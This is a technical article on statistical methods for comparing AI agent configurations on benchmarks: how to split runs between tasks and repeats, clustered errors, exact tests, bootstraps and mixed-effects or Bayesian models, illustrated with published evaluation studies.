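Orlanski and colleagues built this kind of repetition into their benchmark, LibraryDesignBench. An agent first designs a library from a specification. Three less capable agents then use the library to write programs, which score well if they pass their tests and are about as simple as an expert's. The benchmark has 15 libraries to design and 242 programming problems. Each designer starts from scratch three times on every library, which produces 45 libraries and 2,178 programs.

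A design flaw in one library can spoil many of the programs that use it, so the programs are not independent evidence about the designer. Orlanski and colleagues therefore average all the scores from one library and count that average as one observation. For each design task p, they calculate the variance s_p² of the three averages, then combine the 15 variances:

standard error = (1/15) × √(Σ s_p²/3)

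This compares each library only with the other two for the same task, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 48.9, with a 95% interval of 48.0 to 49.9. That width implies two libraries by Opus for the same task typically differed by about 4 points. A team that evaluated just one library, however thoroughly, could not have measured this difference. Three repeats give only a rough estimate of each variance, and Orlanski and colleagues warn that the interval's true coverage may not be 95%.

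The intervals reflect the variation expected if the same designer repeated the same 15 tasks and the same three agents used the libraries. They don't include variation from the choice of tasks, which Orlanski and colleagues acknowledge, or from the choice of user agents and scaffold. Opus scored 2.3 points higher than the human-written production libraries, whose interval was 46.1 to 47.2, so its lead on these tasks is clear. Whether it would lead on other libraries depends on how much its advantage varies from task to task. If the standard deviation of that advantage is above about 4 points, a 2.3-point lead over 15 tasks would not be significant. The evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one user agent is better, because the same designers took the top three places with all three agents.

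The study also tested a prompt with detailed guidance on designing for agents, with instructions to sketch programs that would use the library, include runnable examples and test the design with subagents. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 44.1 to 46.4. The repeated designs make this good evidence that the prompt helps Astra on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that such guidance helps in general, because the study tested only one such prompt on one model and did not test the parts of the guidance separately.

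### Choosing a prompt to ship

A developer who is about to deploy either A or B can reasonably ignore most of this. Users will receive one exact prompt, so any peculiarity of its wording is part of what the developer wants to measure. Testing ten other wordings would take far more runs and wouldn't affect the decision. The same applies to a prompt produced by an optimiser. One search is enough to find a prompt worth shipping, as long as the developer tests it on tasks that the optimiser didn't use.

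The result applies only to the configurations tested, so it may not hold after the developer rewrites the prompt or switches models. A team that edits its prompts every week may want to know whether the test-first idea still works when reworded. This also matters to anyone who recommends the idea to other teams, because those teams will write their own versions.

Even the narrow claim can go wrong if the developer tried many prompts and reports only the winner's score. Messing gives the expected exaggeration when K equally good versions compete as

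exaggeration = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error and the Zs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten equally good prompts with independent errors of 2 points each, the best will score about 3 points too high on average. Messing cites a case in which 27 private versions of Meta's Llama 4 went through Chatbot Arena before launch and only the best score became public. The developer can avoid this bias by testing the winning prompt again on tasks that played no part in choosing it.

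## Should the budget go to more tasks or more runs?

A team with a budget of 500 runs per configuration could run 500 tasks once each, 50 tasks ten times each, or something in between. If it wants to know which configuration does better on new tasks, and suitable tasks cost nothing to obtain, it should run as many different tasks as it can.

### Why new tasks usually win

With n tasks and B runs in total, the variance of one configuration's average score, split as before into a part between tasks (σ_b²) and a part between runs of the same task (σ_w²), is

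σ_b²/n + σ_w²/B

For a fixed total number of runs, the second term stays the same however the runs are divided among tasks, while the first shrinks as the number of tasks, n, grows. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend adding tasks until no more are available, and only then adding runs per task. In their example with 400 runs, the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 tasks once each would cut the standard error of the 100-task design by almost half.

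A comparison of two configurations on the same tasks follows the same rule, with 2I in place of σ_b² and 2R in place of σ_w². I is again the task-by-configuration interaction and R the variance between runs of one task. With I = 0.03 and R = 0.10, as in the earlier example, these are the standard errors of the difference in percentage points for 500 runs of each configuration:

| Tasks × runs of each | 500 × 1 | 250 × 2 | 100 × 5 | 50 × 10 | 10 × 50 |
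|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about new tasks | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Claim about the tested tasks | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Only the total number of runs affects precision when a claim is about the tested tasks alone. A team tuning an agent for ten fixed jobs loses no precision by running each job 50 times.

If the team runs every task only once, it can't tell a task that an agent always fails from one that it fails half the time. Running 250 tasks twice raises the standard error only from 2.3 to 2.5 points, and it lets the team estimate I and R for its own agent.

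Once a team has used all its tasks, extra runs still help, but each one helps less. With 50 tasks, the standard error for generalizing to new tasks is 7.2 points after one run of each task, 4.5 after five and 4.0 after ten, and it can never fall below 3.5 however many runs are added.

### When repeated runs do almost as well

Wang seems to advise the opposite, averaging several answers to each question. Most of the noise in Wang's paired comparisons came from variation between answers to the same question, so averaging can make a test much more sensitive. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models that solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 points for a significant result in an unpaired test with one answer per problem. Pairing or averaging alone reduces that to 8 points, and the two together reduce it to between 2 and 4.

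Averaging also helped when Wang compared two coding models on SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, the difference between the models was 1.7 times its standard error, which is not quite significant. After averaging the results of five consecutive training checkpoints, the difference was 3.5 times its standard error.

These results are consistent with the allocation rule, because Wang kept the questions the same and measured what more answers would add. The rule compares rerunning an old task with running a new one, and a new task reduces both kinds of noise because it also adds a run. If a team has run each task once and can double its runs, then with I = 0.03 and R = 0.10, rerunning the old tasks would cut the variance of the difference by 38%, while running the same number of new tasks would cut it by 50%. For two configurations as similar as Wang's coding models, I is only about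 0.003, and the reductions are 49% and 50%. New tasks are still slightly better, but a team that has to write them could reasonably prefer reruns.

The benefit of reruns also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of how well models understand short programs, most of the noise at a temperature of 0.8 came from variation between answers to the same question. At 0.2, the total noise was about the same, but most of it came from variation between questions. This fits Miller's calculation that lowering the temperature moves variance from answers to questions, where reruns can't average it out.

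Wang also warns that an average over many runs may not measure what users care about. Suppose agent A has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while agent B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, 50% to A's 10%. But if a user can check answers reliably and let the agent try many times, A will eventually solve every problem, while B will still solve only half.

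### Where "five runs" comes from

Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs of each. They tested 432 configurations five times on each of four tasks, for a total of 8,640 runs. Each task required the agent to find and operate a specialist scientific model. The tasks were using images to estimate the distance of galaxies, answering astronomy questions, recognising a type of DNA sequence, and predicting how RNA folds.

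The results varied widely between repeats. In 42% of the combinations of configuration and task, the agent submitted an answer in some runs but ran out of time in others. That share ranged from 18% to 72% across tasks.

The study's ICC, with the configuration as the cluster, was 0.461 for genuine attempts, meaning runs that clearly beat a trivial answer, and 0.394 for all runs that submitted an answer. This ICC is also the *reliability* of a single run, the share of its variance that reflects real differences between configurations. Averaging T runs raises the reliability to

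T × ICC / [1 + (T − 1) × ICC]

which psychologists call the Spearman-Brown formula. Wiedmann and colleagues aim for a reliability of 0.8, a common threshold. Setting the expression equal to 0.8 and solving for T gives

T = 4 × (1 − ICC) / ICC

For an ICC of 0.461, T is 4.7, which rounds up to five. For an ICC of 0.394, it is 6.2.

The figure of 4.7 pools three of the tasks, which differ widely. Among genuine attempts, the DNA task needs 4.1 runs, the galaxy task 7.1 and the RNA task 7.4. The astronomy questions, which the pooled figure leaves out, need 54. On those questions, 99.8% of runs used the same weak specialist model, so the configurations scored almost alike. The required number of runs therefore depends on how different the configurations are, as well as on how noisy the agent is. The 432 configurations ranged from agents with no background information to agents with a full recipe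 for the task. Two prompts that differ by one sentence would probably score much closer together and need many more runs to tell apart.

A reliability of 0.8 is also a weaker standard than it sounds. At that level, random error in a configuration's average has a standard deviation half that of the true scores. If the true scores follow a normal distribution, a test on two randomly chosen configurations would find a significant difference only about 38% of the time. Five runs are enough to put a varied group of configurations in roughly the right order, but often too few to choose between two of them. On the galaxy task, the 95% interval around one configuration's five-run average typically extended above and below it by 92% of the gap between the scores of a trivial answer and the specialist model.

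These calculations also leave out the 19% of runs that timed out. A team that counts timeouts as failures, because its users would face the same limit, would get a different ICC.

Adding runs per configuration and adding tasks solve different problems. Wiedmann and colleagues calculated reliability separately for each task, so five runs help to show which configuration is better at folding RNA, but not which is better at a task outside the four tested.

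Their design does use runs efficiently. They tested every combination of the five settings, so each run contributes to five comparisons. Each of the four levels of background information has 540 runs per task, even though each configuration has only five. But averaging across configurations can hide opposite effects. More time raised the largest model's scores and lowered the smallest model's, so a developer who uses one model should look at that model's results.

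### When extra tasks stop helping

Hardy and colleagues gave their study the subtitle *More Tasks Won't (Always) Fix an Agent Leaderboard*. From their data on nine benchmarks, which come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they predicted how reliable a ranking would become with more tasks or more scaffolds. For a ranking of models from n tasks and s scaffolds, their formula is

reliability = σ²_m / [σ²_m + σ²_mt/n + σ²_ms/s + σ²_e/(ns)]

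Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mt measures how much a model's relative performance changes from task to task, σ²_ms measures how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and σ²_e is the remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks every error term except σ²_ms/s, which was often large because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 web-browsing tasks, the reliability of the model ranking was 0.148, and unlimited tasks would have raised it only to 0.153. The largest gain on any benchmark would have been from 0.572 to 0.669, on TAU-bench Airline, which has 50 customer-service tasks. These estimates are rough because few scaffolds were available. Hardy and colleagues also had almost no repeated runs, so they could not separate run-to-run noise from the other variation in σ²_e.

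Hardy and colleagues' warning applies to claims about a model across scaffolds, where each scaffold is one observation. It doesn't apply to a developer choosing between two configurations, because the scaffold is part of what they will ship. When Hardy and colleagues ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994, and more tasks reduced all the remaining error.

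A benchmark with very high reliability may still be unable to separate two similar agents. If the true scores of the agents on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 15 points, a reliability of 0.97 leaves enough error that two agents must differ by about 7 points for the difference to be significant.

Hardy and colleagues also found that the choice of benchmarks can matter more than the number of tasks. With the same total number of tasks, using nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running everything cost more than $47,000, while about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71. The allocation rule for tasks and runs also applies to benchmarks and tasks, because tasks within a benchmark resemble one another just as runs of a task do. Adding benchmarks helps only if the claim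 covers all those kinds of work; the developer of a coding agent, for example, would learn little from tasks about changing flights.

Extra tasks also stop helping once the answer is clear. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, measured how much of a benchmark an evaluator could skip and still reach the same verdict about two agents. Huang took published results for pairs of agents and simulated revealing the tasks gradually, in hundreds of orders. At each stage, Huang applied a decision rule to determine whether one agent was better than the other by a chosen margin or the comparison was still unresolved. A share of the tasks counted as sufficient if the rule was wrong in at most 5% of cases in either direction and left at most 25% of comparisons unresolved. The tasks revealed so far also had to cover the benchmark's main groups, such as its code repositories,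 in roughly the right proportions.

| Share of tasks needed | Any lead | Lead above 5 points | Lead above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (585 tasks) | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (278 tasks) | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (about 500 tasks) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) | over 95% | 55% | 35% |

AppWorld, which tests agents that operate apps by writing code, needed only about 88 tasks. Its agents' scores are far apart, with 108 of the 153 pairs differing by more than 10 points. Two versions of one agent will usually score much closer together, so a team should not expect 15% of a benchmark to be enough to compare them.

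The 90% figure for SWE-bench Verified is harder to interpret. With a quarter of the tasks, the rule rarely gave a wrong answer, but it left 94% of comparisons unresolved. Small differences between agents can't be the main reason, since 54 of the 78 pairs differ by more than 10 points. Huang found that going from 75% to 90% of the tasks improved the coverage of repositories and brought the unresolved share below the limit, so the coverage requirement may explain much of the 90% figure. Relaxing that requirement by one task per repository also made 75% of SWE-bench Lite sufficient for detecting any lead.

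Huang aims to match the verdict of the completed benchmark, which may itself be due to chance. If one agent leads by a single task out of 300, a shorter test that picks the same agent does not show that the agent is better on new tasks.

### How many tasks does a 3-point difference need?

Adapting Bjarnason and colleagues' formula for sweeps gives the number of tasks needed for the same 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level:

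n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2I + 2R/T) / Δ²

With Δ = 0.03 and R = 0.10, a claim about new tasks needs this many:

| Runs of each task | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I = 0.03 | 2,300 | 1,400 | 870 | 700 | 520 |
| I = 0.003 | 1,800 | 920 | 400 | 230 | 52 |

With the larger interaction, even unlimited runs of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks would give slightly less than an 80% chance. With the smaller one, four runs of each task by each configuration would be enough. Going from one run per task to five reduces the number of tasks needed in both rows, but it nearly doubles the total number of runs in the first row and adds only about a tenth in the second.

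If the claim covers only the tested tasks, I drops out of the formula, and the team needs about 1,740 total runs of each configuration, regardless of the number of tasks. With 50 tasks, that is about 35 runs per task for each configuration.

The team with 50 tasks and ten runs of each had a standard error of 4.0 points for new tasks. If one configuration is truly 3 points better, that experiment has only about an 11% chance of showing a significant advantage for it. The measured gap would have to be at least 7.8 points to be significant, more than twice the true difference, so a significant advantage found in such a small experiment would exaggerate the improvement.

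A team that doesn't know I and R can use Wang's approximation for one run per task, p(1 − p), as the variance of the difference. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 2,200 tasks when the agents solve half of them, and about 780 when they solve 90%. If many tasks come from the same repository, their results may be correlated, which would increase the number of tasks needed. In that case, adding tasks from new repositories helps more than adding tasks from the old ones.

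### Expensive tasks and cheap reruns

The rule that favours new tasks assumes that a run costs the same whether the task is old or new. In practice, someone may have to write a new task, build its environment and check its grader. Let c be the cost of obtaining a task divided by the cost of running both configurations on it once. For a given budget, the standard error for new tasks is lowest when the number of runs per task is about

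T = √(c × R/I)

or one run, if the formula gives less than one. With I = 0.03 and R = 0.10, the best number is about two runs if a task costs as much as a pair of runs, six if it costs ten times as much, and 13 if it costs 50 times as much. For two very similar configurations, with I = 0.003, these numbers rise to about 6, 18 and 41.

Suppose a new task costs $50 and running each configuration on it once costs $1 in total. With the larger interaction, detecting a 3-point difference would cost about $116,000 with one run per task and about $41,000 with 13 runs per task. If the tasks already exist and each run takes hours, c is close to zero and one run per task is best.

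Wiedmann and colleagues put a lot of work into preparing tasks, but runs were inexpensive. They narrowed 550 papers to 255 candidates, chose four tasks, and reproduced the original evaluation of each specialist model. After that, a run cost between $0.11 and $0.42 on average. Repeating runs was a sensible way to compare many configurations on those tasks, but more runs could not make four tasks a good sample of scientific work.

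Some tasks also cost much more to run than others, and leaving out the expensive ones can distort the result. In Huang's tau-bench data, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much to run as the full set, but those tasks never covered the three customer-service domains in the required proportions. When the evaluator had to decide from them anyway, it missed four of the five cases in which one agent led by more than 5 points, and both cases in which the lead was more than 10.

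A safer way to save money is to keep every task but run the expensive ones less often. For a fixed set of tasks, the most efficient number of runs for each task is proportional to √(R_i/c_i), where R_i is the task's run-to-run variance and c_i is the cost of one run. If two tasks are equally noisy and one costs four times as much to run, it should get half as many runs. The team should choose the run counts from earlier data, before it sees the new scores. It should then average the runs within each task before averaging across tasks, so that cheap tasks don't count for more than expensive ones.

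## Which analysis fits which design?

Several statistical methods can handle repeated runs of the same tasks. They usually agree when there are a hundred or more tasks but can disagree badly when there are few. A small data set is enough to show why.

### Eight tasks, five runs each

Suppose a team runs configurations A and B five times on each of eight tasks. These are the numbers of runs that pass:

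| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 34 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 8 |

A passes 85% of its 40 runs and B passes 65%, a gap of 20 percentage points. The overall pass rate is 75%, so in the pooled test the standard error of the difference is √(0.75 × 0.25 × 2/40), or 9.7 points. The gap is 2.07 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.04.

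Five of A's eight extra passes come from task 7, which A solves in all five runs and B in none. Without that task, A passes 29 of its 35 runs and B passes 26, and the pooled p-value is 0.38. The pooled test counts task 7 as five pieces of evidence about other tasks, although the team has seen only one task of that kind.

If the claim covers only these eight tasks, all the runs count. A suitable exact test divides each task's ten runs between A and B in every possible way. It never moves a run to another task, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't affect the result. A gap of at least eight passes in either direction occurs in about 3% of the divisions, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. The pooled test happens to give a similar p-value, but it uses the wrong standard error.

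### Testing the task differences

For a claim about new tasks, the simplest method is to reduce each task to one number, its difference in pass rate. The differences are 0, 0, 20, 0, 0, 20, 100 and 20 points. Their mean is 20 and their standard deviation is 33.8, so the standard error is 33.8/√8, or 12.0 points. A paired t-test with seven degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.14 and a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 48 points.

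The t-test assumes that tasks are independent and that their average difference is roughly normally distributed. With eight tasks and one very large difference, the normal approximation is poor, and a larger win can even raise the p-value. If A had won task 7 by one run instead of five, the gap would have shrunk to 10 points, but the p-value would have fallen to 0.03. This happens because the large difference on task 7 raises the standard error proportionally more than the mean.

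A *sign-flip test* avoids the normal approximation. It assumes that, if neither A nor B had a real advantage, a difference of any given size would be equally likely to favor either one. Four tasks have a difference, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign the signs. Only two of them, all positive and all negative, give a total gap of eight passes, so the p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. It would still be 0.125 if A had won task 7 by a single run. Like the sign test, the sign-flip test needs at least six tasks that differ to give a p-value below 0.05. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, lists every pattern of signs for up to 12 items and samples patterns at random for more.

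The *task-level bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, keeping all the runs of each task together. It draws eight tasks at random from the original eight, with replacement, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. It then calculates the average difference for the resampled tasks, repeats both steps thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval.

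Here that interval runs from about 2.5 to 45 points, so the result looks significant. But only four tasks showed a difference and none favoured B, so no resample can favour B either. The interval therefore doesn't account for the possibility that B might win some of the next eight tasks.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested many such methods in simulations with 15 to 100 items. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow almost everywhere, and for paired pass/fail results none reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. One variant, the smooth bootstrap, was wide enough for other kinds of score but became too wide as the data grew. For paired scores that aren't pass/fail, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which flips the signs of the ranked differences and also gives 0.125 here. Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics for fewer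 than 15 items, so it would report none for this data set.

If each configuration runs only once per task, every difference is −1, 0 or 1, and the sign-flip test becomes the exact sign test on tasks where the two results differ, also called the exact McNemar test. For a confidence interval on such data, Arawjo recommends a formula by Bonett and Price, which had better worst-case coverage in the simulations than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for paired results.

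### Clustered standard errors

A team can also leave the runs as separate observations and correct the standard error. Miller gives formulas for language-model evaluations, where the basic unit is a question. If dᵢ is the difference between two models on question i, d̄ is the average difference and n is the number of questions, the paired standard error is

√[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))]

This is the standard error that the t-test used above, with tasks in place of questions. When questions come in related groups, Miller uses

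(1/n) × √[Σ_c (Σ_i (d_ic − d̄))²]

where d_ic is the difference on question i in cluster c. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If all the questions in a cluster favour the same model, their deviations reinforce each other and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel. The same formula works for one model's average score, with scores instead of differences.

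Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains each mathematics question in ten languages. The last column is the effective sample size, calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive error | Clustered error | Ratio | Effective questions |
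|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,900 |

DROP has about 16 questions per passage, compared with three in RACE-H, but cluster size explains only part of the contrast between their ratios. Scores within a passage also appear more correlated in DROP, since the ratios imply an ICC of roughly 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H. These ratios apply to one model's average score. When two models answer the same questions, the difficulty of a passage partly cancels, so the ratio for the difference between their scores may be smaller. Miller did not publish measured ratios for differences.

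In the eight-task example, the clusters are tasks and the clustered formula gives a standard error of 11.2 points. That is slightly below the t-test's 12.0, because the formula has no correction for a small number of clusters. With G clusters of equal size, its result is too small by a factor of √((G − 1)/G). Miller also multiplies by 1.96 to get a 95% interval, whereas eight clusters need 2.36. Together these raise the apparent strength of the evidence:

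| Analysis of the eight tasks | p-value | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled test on runs | 0.04 | 1 to 39 |
| Clustered standard error, uncorrected | 0.07 | −2 to 42 |
| Paired t-test on tasks | 0.14 | −8 to 48 |
| Sign-flip test on tasks | 0.125 | — |
| Task-level bootstrap | — | 2.5 to 45 |

The uncorrected method is safe for Miller's benchmarks, which have hundreds of clusters. For smaller numbers, if cluster averages follow a normal distribution and clusters are equal in size, a nominal 5% test gives false positives this often:

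| Clusters | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 19% | 11% | 9% | 7% | 6% |

In this simple case, multiplying the standard error by √(G/(G − 1)) and using a t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom removes the problem and gives the same result as a t-test on the cluster averages. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, covers the harder case of clusters with very different sizes. One common remedy is the wild cluster bootstrap, which randomly flips the signs of whole clusters' deviations and recalculates the test statistic each time.

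### Tasks that share a repository or a template

Tasks can also form clusters. Ten versions of a task that differ only in names and numbers share a template, and a configuration that misreads the template will probably fail all ten. If the team wants to generalize to new kinds of task, the template is the unit of analysis, and the ten versions are closer to repeated runs than to independent tasks.

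Repositories (the codebases that programming tasks come from) are a harder case. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from only 12 repositories. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) uses 100 of these tasks, including 80 drawn at random, and half of the 100 come from Django. According to *SWE-bench* (2023), the median task in the original benchmark involves a codebase of almost 1,900 files and 400,000 lines. A prompt that happens to help an agent find its way around Django or run Django's tests could help on dozens of tasks.

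The right unit of analysis again depends on the claim. A team that wants to know how A and B compare on other bugs in the same 12 repositories can treat the repositories as fixed and the task as the unit. A bootstrap should then resample tasks within each repository, so that each repository keeps its share of the tasks. If the team's users work on other codebases, the repository is the unit.

This can leave too few observations to detect a difference. In the eight-task example, suppose tasks 1 to 4 come from one repository and tasks 5 to 8 from another. A leads by 5 points in one repository and by 35 in the other. A t-test on these two differences gives a p-value of 0.41.

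Having 12 repositories sounds much better than having two, but their sizes matter. If repository r supplies a share s_r of the tasks, differences between repositories affect the overall average as much as they would with

1 / Σs_r²

repositories of equal size. In a panel where Django supplies half the tasks, this number can't exceed four, however many repositories supply the other half. If A's true advantage varies between repositories with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error for new repositories is therefore at least 1.5 points, even with unlimited tasks and runs.

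Averaging within each repository first and then weighting all repositories equally would stop Django from dominating. But a repository with two tasks would then count as much as Django, which adds noise and changes what the average means. Reporting the difference separately for Django and for the other repositories is more informative, because it shows readers whether A's whole lead comes from Django.

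Smaller subsets can make the problem worse. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified that has roughly the same distribution of difficulty and performance as the full benchmark and needs 5 gigabytes of storage instead of 130. Matching the difficulty makes the average score comparable but doesn't preserve the number of repositories.

Economists often make a similar choice, such as whether to cluster pupils by classroom or by school. *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023) proposes formal tests of whether the finer level is enough. With 12 unequal repositories, a non-significant result would be weak evidence that repositories don't matter. Hurlbert's fox researcher likewise could not justify pooling by failing to find a difference between two plots. The clustering level should depend mainly on which codebases the claim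 covers.

### Mixed-effects models

A *mixed-effects logistic model* analyses the individual passes and failures without averaging them first. If p is the probability that a run passes, the model is

log[p/(1 − p)] = baseline + configuration effect + task effect + task-by-configuration effect

The left-hand side is the log-odds of passing. The configuration effect is a fixed number to estimate. The model treats the last two effects as random draws from normal distributions, and the software estimates how widely they vary.

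On the log-odds scale, an improvement that raises a pass rate from 50% to 60% would raise one of 98% only to 98.7%. This is often more realistic than assuming that a prompt adds the same number of percentage points to easy and hard tasks. The configuration effect is also in log-odds, so the team has to convert it to a difference in average pass rates before comparing it with benchmark scores.

The last term in the model, the interaction, is easy to forget. A guide from tidyverse, a collection of packages for the statistical language R, compares three language models on 25 programming questions with three runs each. Its statistical model has a random effect for each question but none for the interaction between question and language model. This in effect assumes that one language model's advantage over another is the same on every question, apart from run-to-run noise. The p-value for any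 difference among the three language models falls from 0.86 with one run per question to 0.27 with all three. Neither is significant, but with enough runs almost any difference would become significant, even on the same 25 questions.

Leaving out the interaction can produce more false positives than pooling does. With 50 tasks, ten runs of each, and the variances from the earlier example, the pooled test had a false-positive rate of 12%. A linear model with only a task effect has a rate of about 29%, because the task effect removes the shared difficulty that made the pooled test stricter. The guide's warning that ignoring repeated measurements makes a test less sensitive holds only when shared difficulty is sufficiently larger than the interaction.

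A linear mixed model that includes the interaction gives the same answer as the paired t-test on task averages when the numbers of runs are equal. The mixed model is more useful when some tasks have more runs than others, or when the team varies prompts, models and time limits together. Mixed models can also gain precision by using data from many systems. NIST analysed 22 language models together and found that mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averaging did, but required more assumptions. A comparison of two configurations provides much less data for estimating how tasks vary.

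With few tasks, the software may estimate the interaction variance as zero only because it has too little data. The fitted model is then equivalent to one without the interaction. Tasks that one configuration always solves and the other never does, like task 7, are also a problem because the log-odds difference that best fits their results is infinite.

### HiBayES and the role of the prior

Bayesian versions avoid these failures by starting with a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for each quantity, and updating it with the data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for such models from the UK AI Security Institute. It uses *partial pooling*, which pulls noisy estimates for individual tasks or domains towards their group's average. The less data a task or domain has, the further its estimate moves.

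Luettgau and colleagues' agent example uses GAIA, with 165 tasks and about ten runs of each task by each model. The success rate on most tasks was either 0 or 100%. A simple binomial model can't produce that pattern because it has no separate rate for each task. They instead use a beta-binomial model, in which every combination of model, task and reasoning effort has its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution. This also allows one AI model to do unexpectedly well on a particular task, an interaction that the R guide leaves out.

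The prior hardly matters when data are plentiful, but it can decide the result when there are only eight tasks. On DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems, both the Bayesian model and an ordinary t-test found that GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the same analysis, the prior for how widely models differ has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near a 50% pass rate. Eight tasks might not provide enough data to outweigh that prior. Luettgau and colleagues advise checking what scores the prior predicts before fitting any data. A team with few tasks should also refit the model with a wider prior and report whether the conclusion changes.

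One of their rules for reading the results needs caution. They call two models different if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. Suppose two independent scores differ by 6 points and each has a standard error of 2. Their intervals overlap, so the rule doesn't call them different, even though the difference is 2.1 times its standard error. The equivalence rule can also mislead, because a configuration with very little data can have an interval wide enough to contain almost any competitor's, which doesn't show that the two are equally good. It is better to use the statistical model to calculate the distribution of the difference itself, and to call the configurations equivalent if nearly all of it lies within a margin chosen in advance, such as 2 points either way.

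These models also require checks that a t-test doesn't. The software explores possible values with several random searches, called chains, which should all settle on the same distribution. If they do, a standard diagnostic called R-hat should be close to 1. This shows that the computation worked, but it doesn't test the model's assumptions.

### Resampling tasks in ClawsBench

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated email, calendar, document, file-storage and messaging services. Of its 44 tasks, 24 test whether the agent avoids harmful actions. The study ran each of 33 combinations of model, scaffold and instructions five times on each task, leaving 7,224 runs after infrastructure failures.

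A pilot with 30 runs per task gave an ICC of 0.48, so the researchers used a task-level bootstrap. They converted each score to a pass or fail, averaged the runs for each task, and resampled the task averages 10,000 times. Claude Opus 4.6 with full instructions succeeded in 63% of runs on the 20 tasks without a safety test, with a 95% interval of 42% to 82%. Treating those 100 runs as independent would have given a narrower interval of about 54% to 72%.

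The published interval is wider than an ICC of 0.48 would produce. It implies an ICC nearer 0.9, which fits the researchers' observation that most scores were close to 0 or above the pass mark. The pilot used a smaller model and only one combination of instructions, so its ICC was a poor estimate of the main experiment's ICC. A team can use a pilot to plan an experiment, but should calculate the final standard error from the final data.

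The bootstrap also fails near 0% and 100%, as normal-approximation intervals do. Without the added instructions, Opus failed every run on the same 20 tasks, and the published interval is 0% to 0%. A Wilson interval based on 20 tasks would extend to about 16%. This flaw doesn't threaten the main finding, because the full instructions raised success rates by 39 to 63 percentage points across the six models in the shared scaffold. But Li and colleagues refined the instructions on the same tasks, and acknowledge that the improvement is an upper bound until someone repeats the test on new ones.

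### Choosing the best of many prompts

Every extra comparison adds a chance of a false positive. If a team compares its current prompt with 20 others that perform equally well, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In practice the tests share a baseline and a set of tasks, which usually lowers this figure but leaves it far above 5%.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. Suppose a team tests ten prompts and the two smallest p-values are 0.004 and 0.009. The smallest becomes 10 × 0.004 = 0.04, which is significant. The next becomes 9 × 0.009 = 0.081, so the method stops there with one significant result.

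The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, and for ten tests it compares the sorted p-values with 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on. Two prompts would pass in the example. This method suits a team drawing up a shortlist to retest, since a few false positives do little harm.

ClawsBench compared six models on three measures, which took 45 tests. The success rates of Opus and the smallest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, differed by 24 points, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.006. Holm's method requires the smallest of 45 p-values to be below about 0.001, so this difference was not significant after correction. It may still be real, because with only 20 tasks the corrected tests could detect only very large differences. If the researchers had planned that one comparison in advance, it would not have needed the correction.

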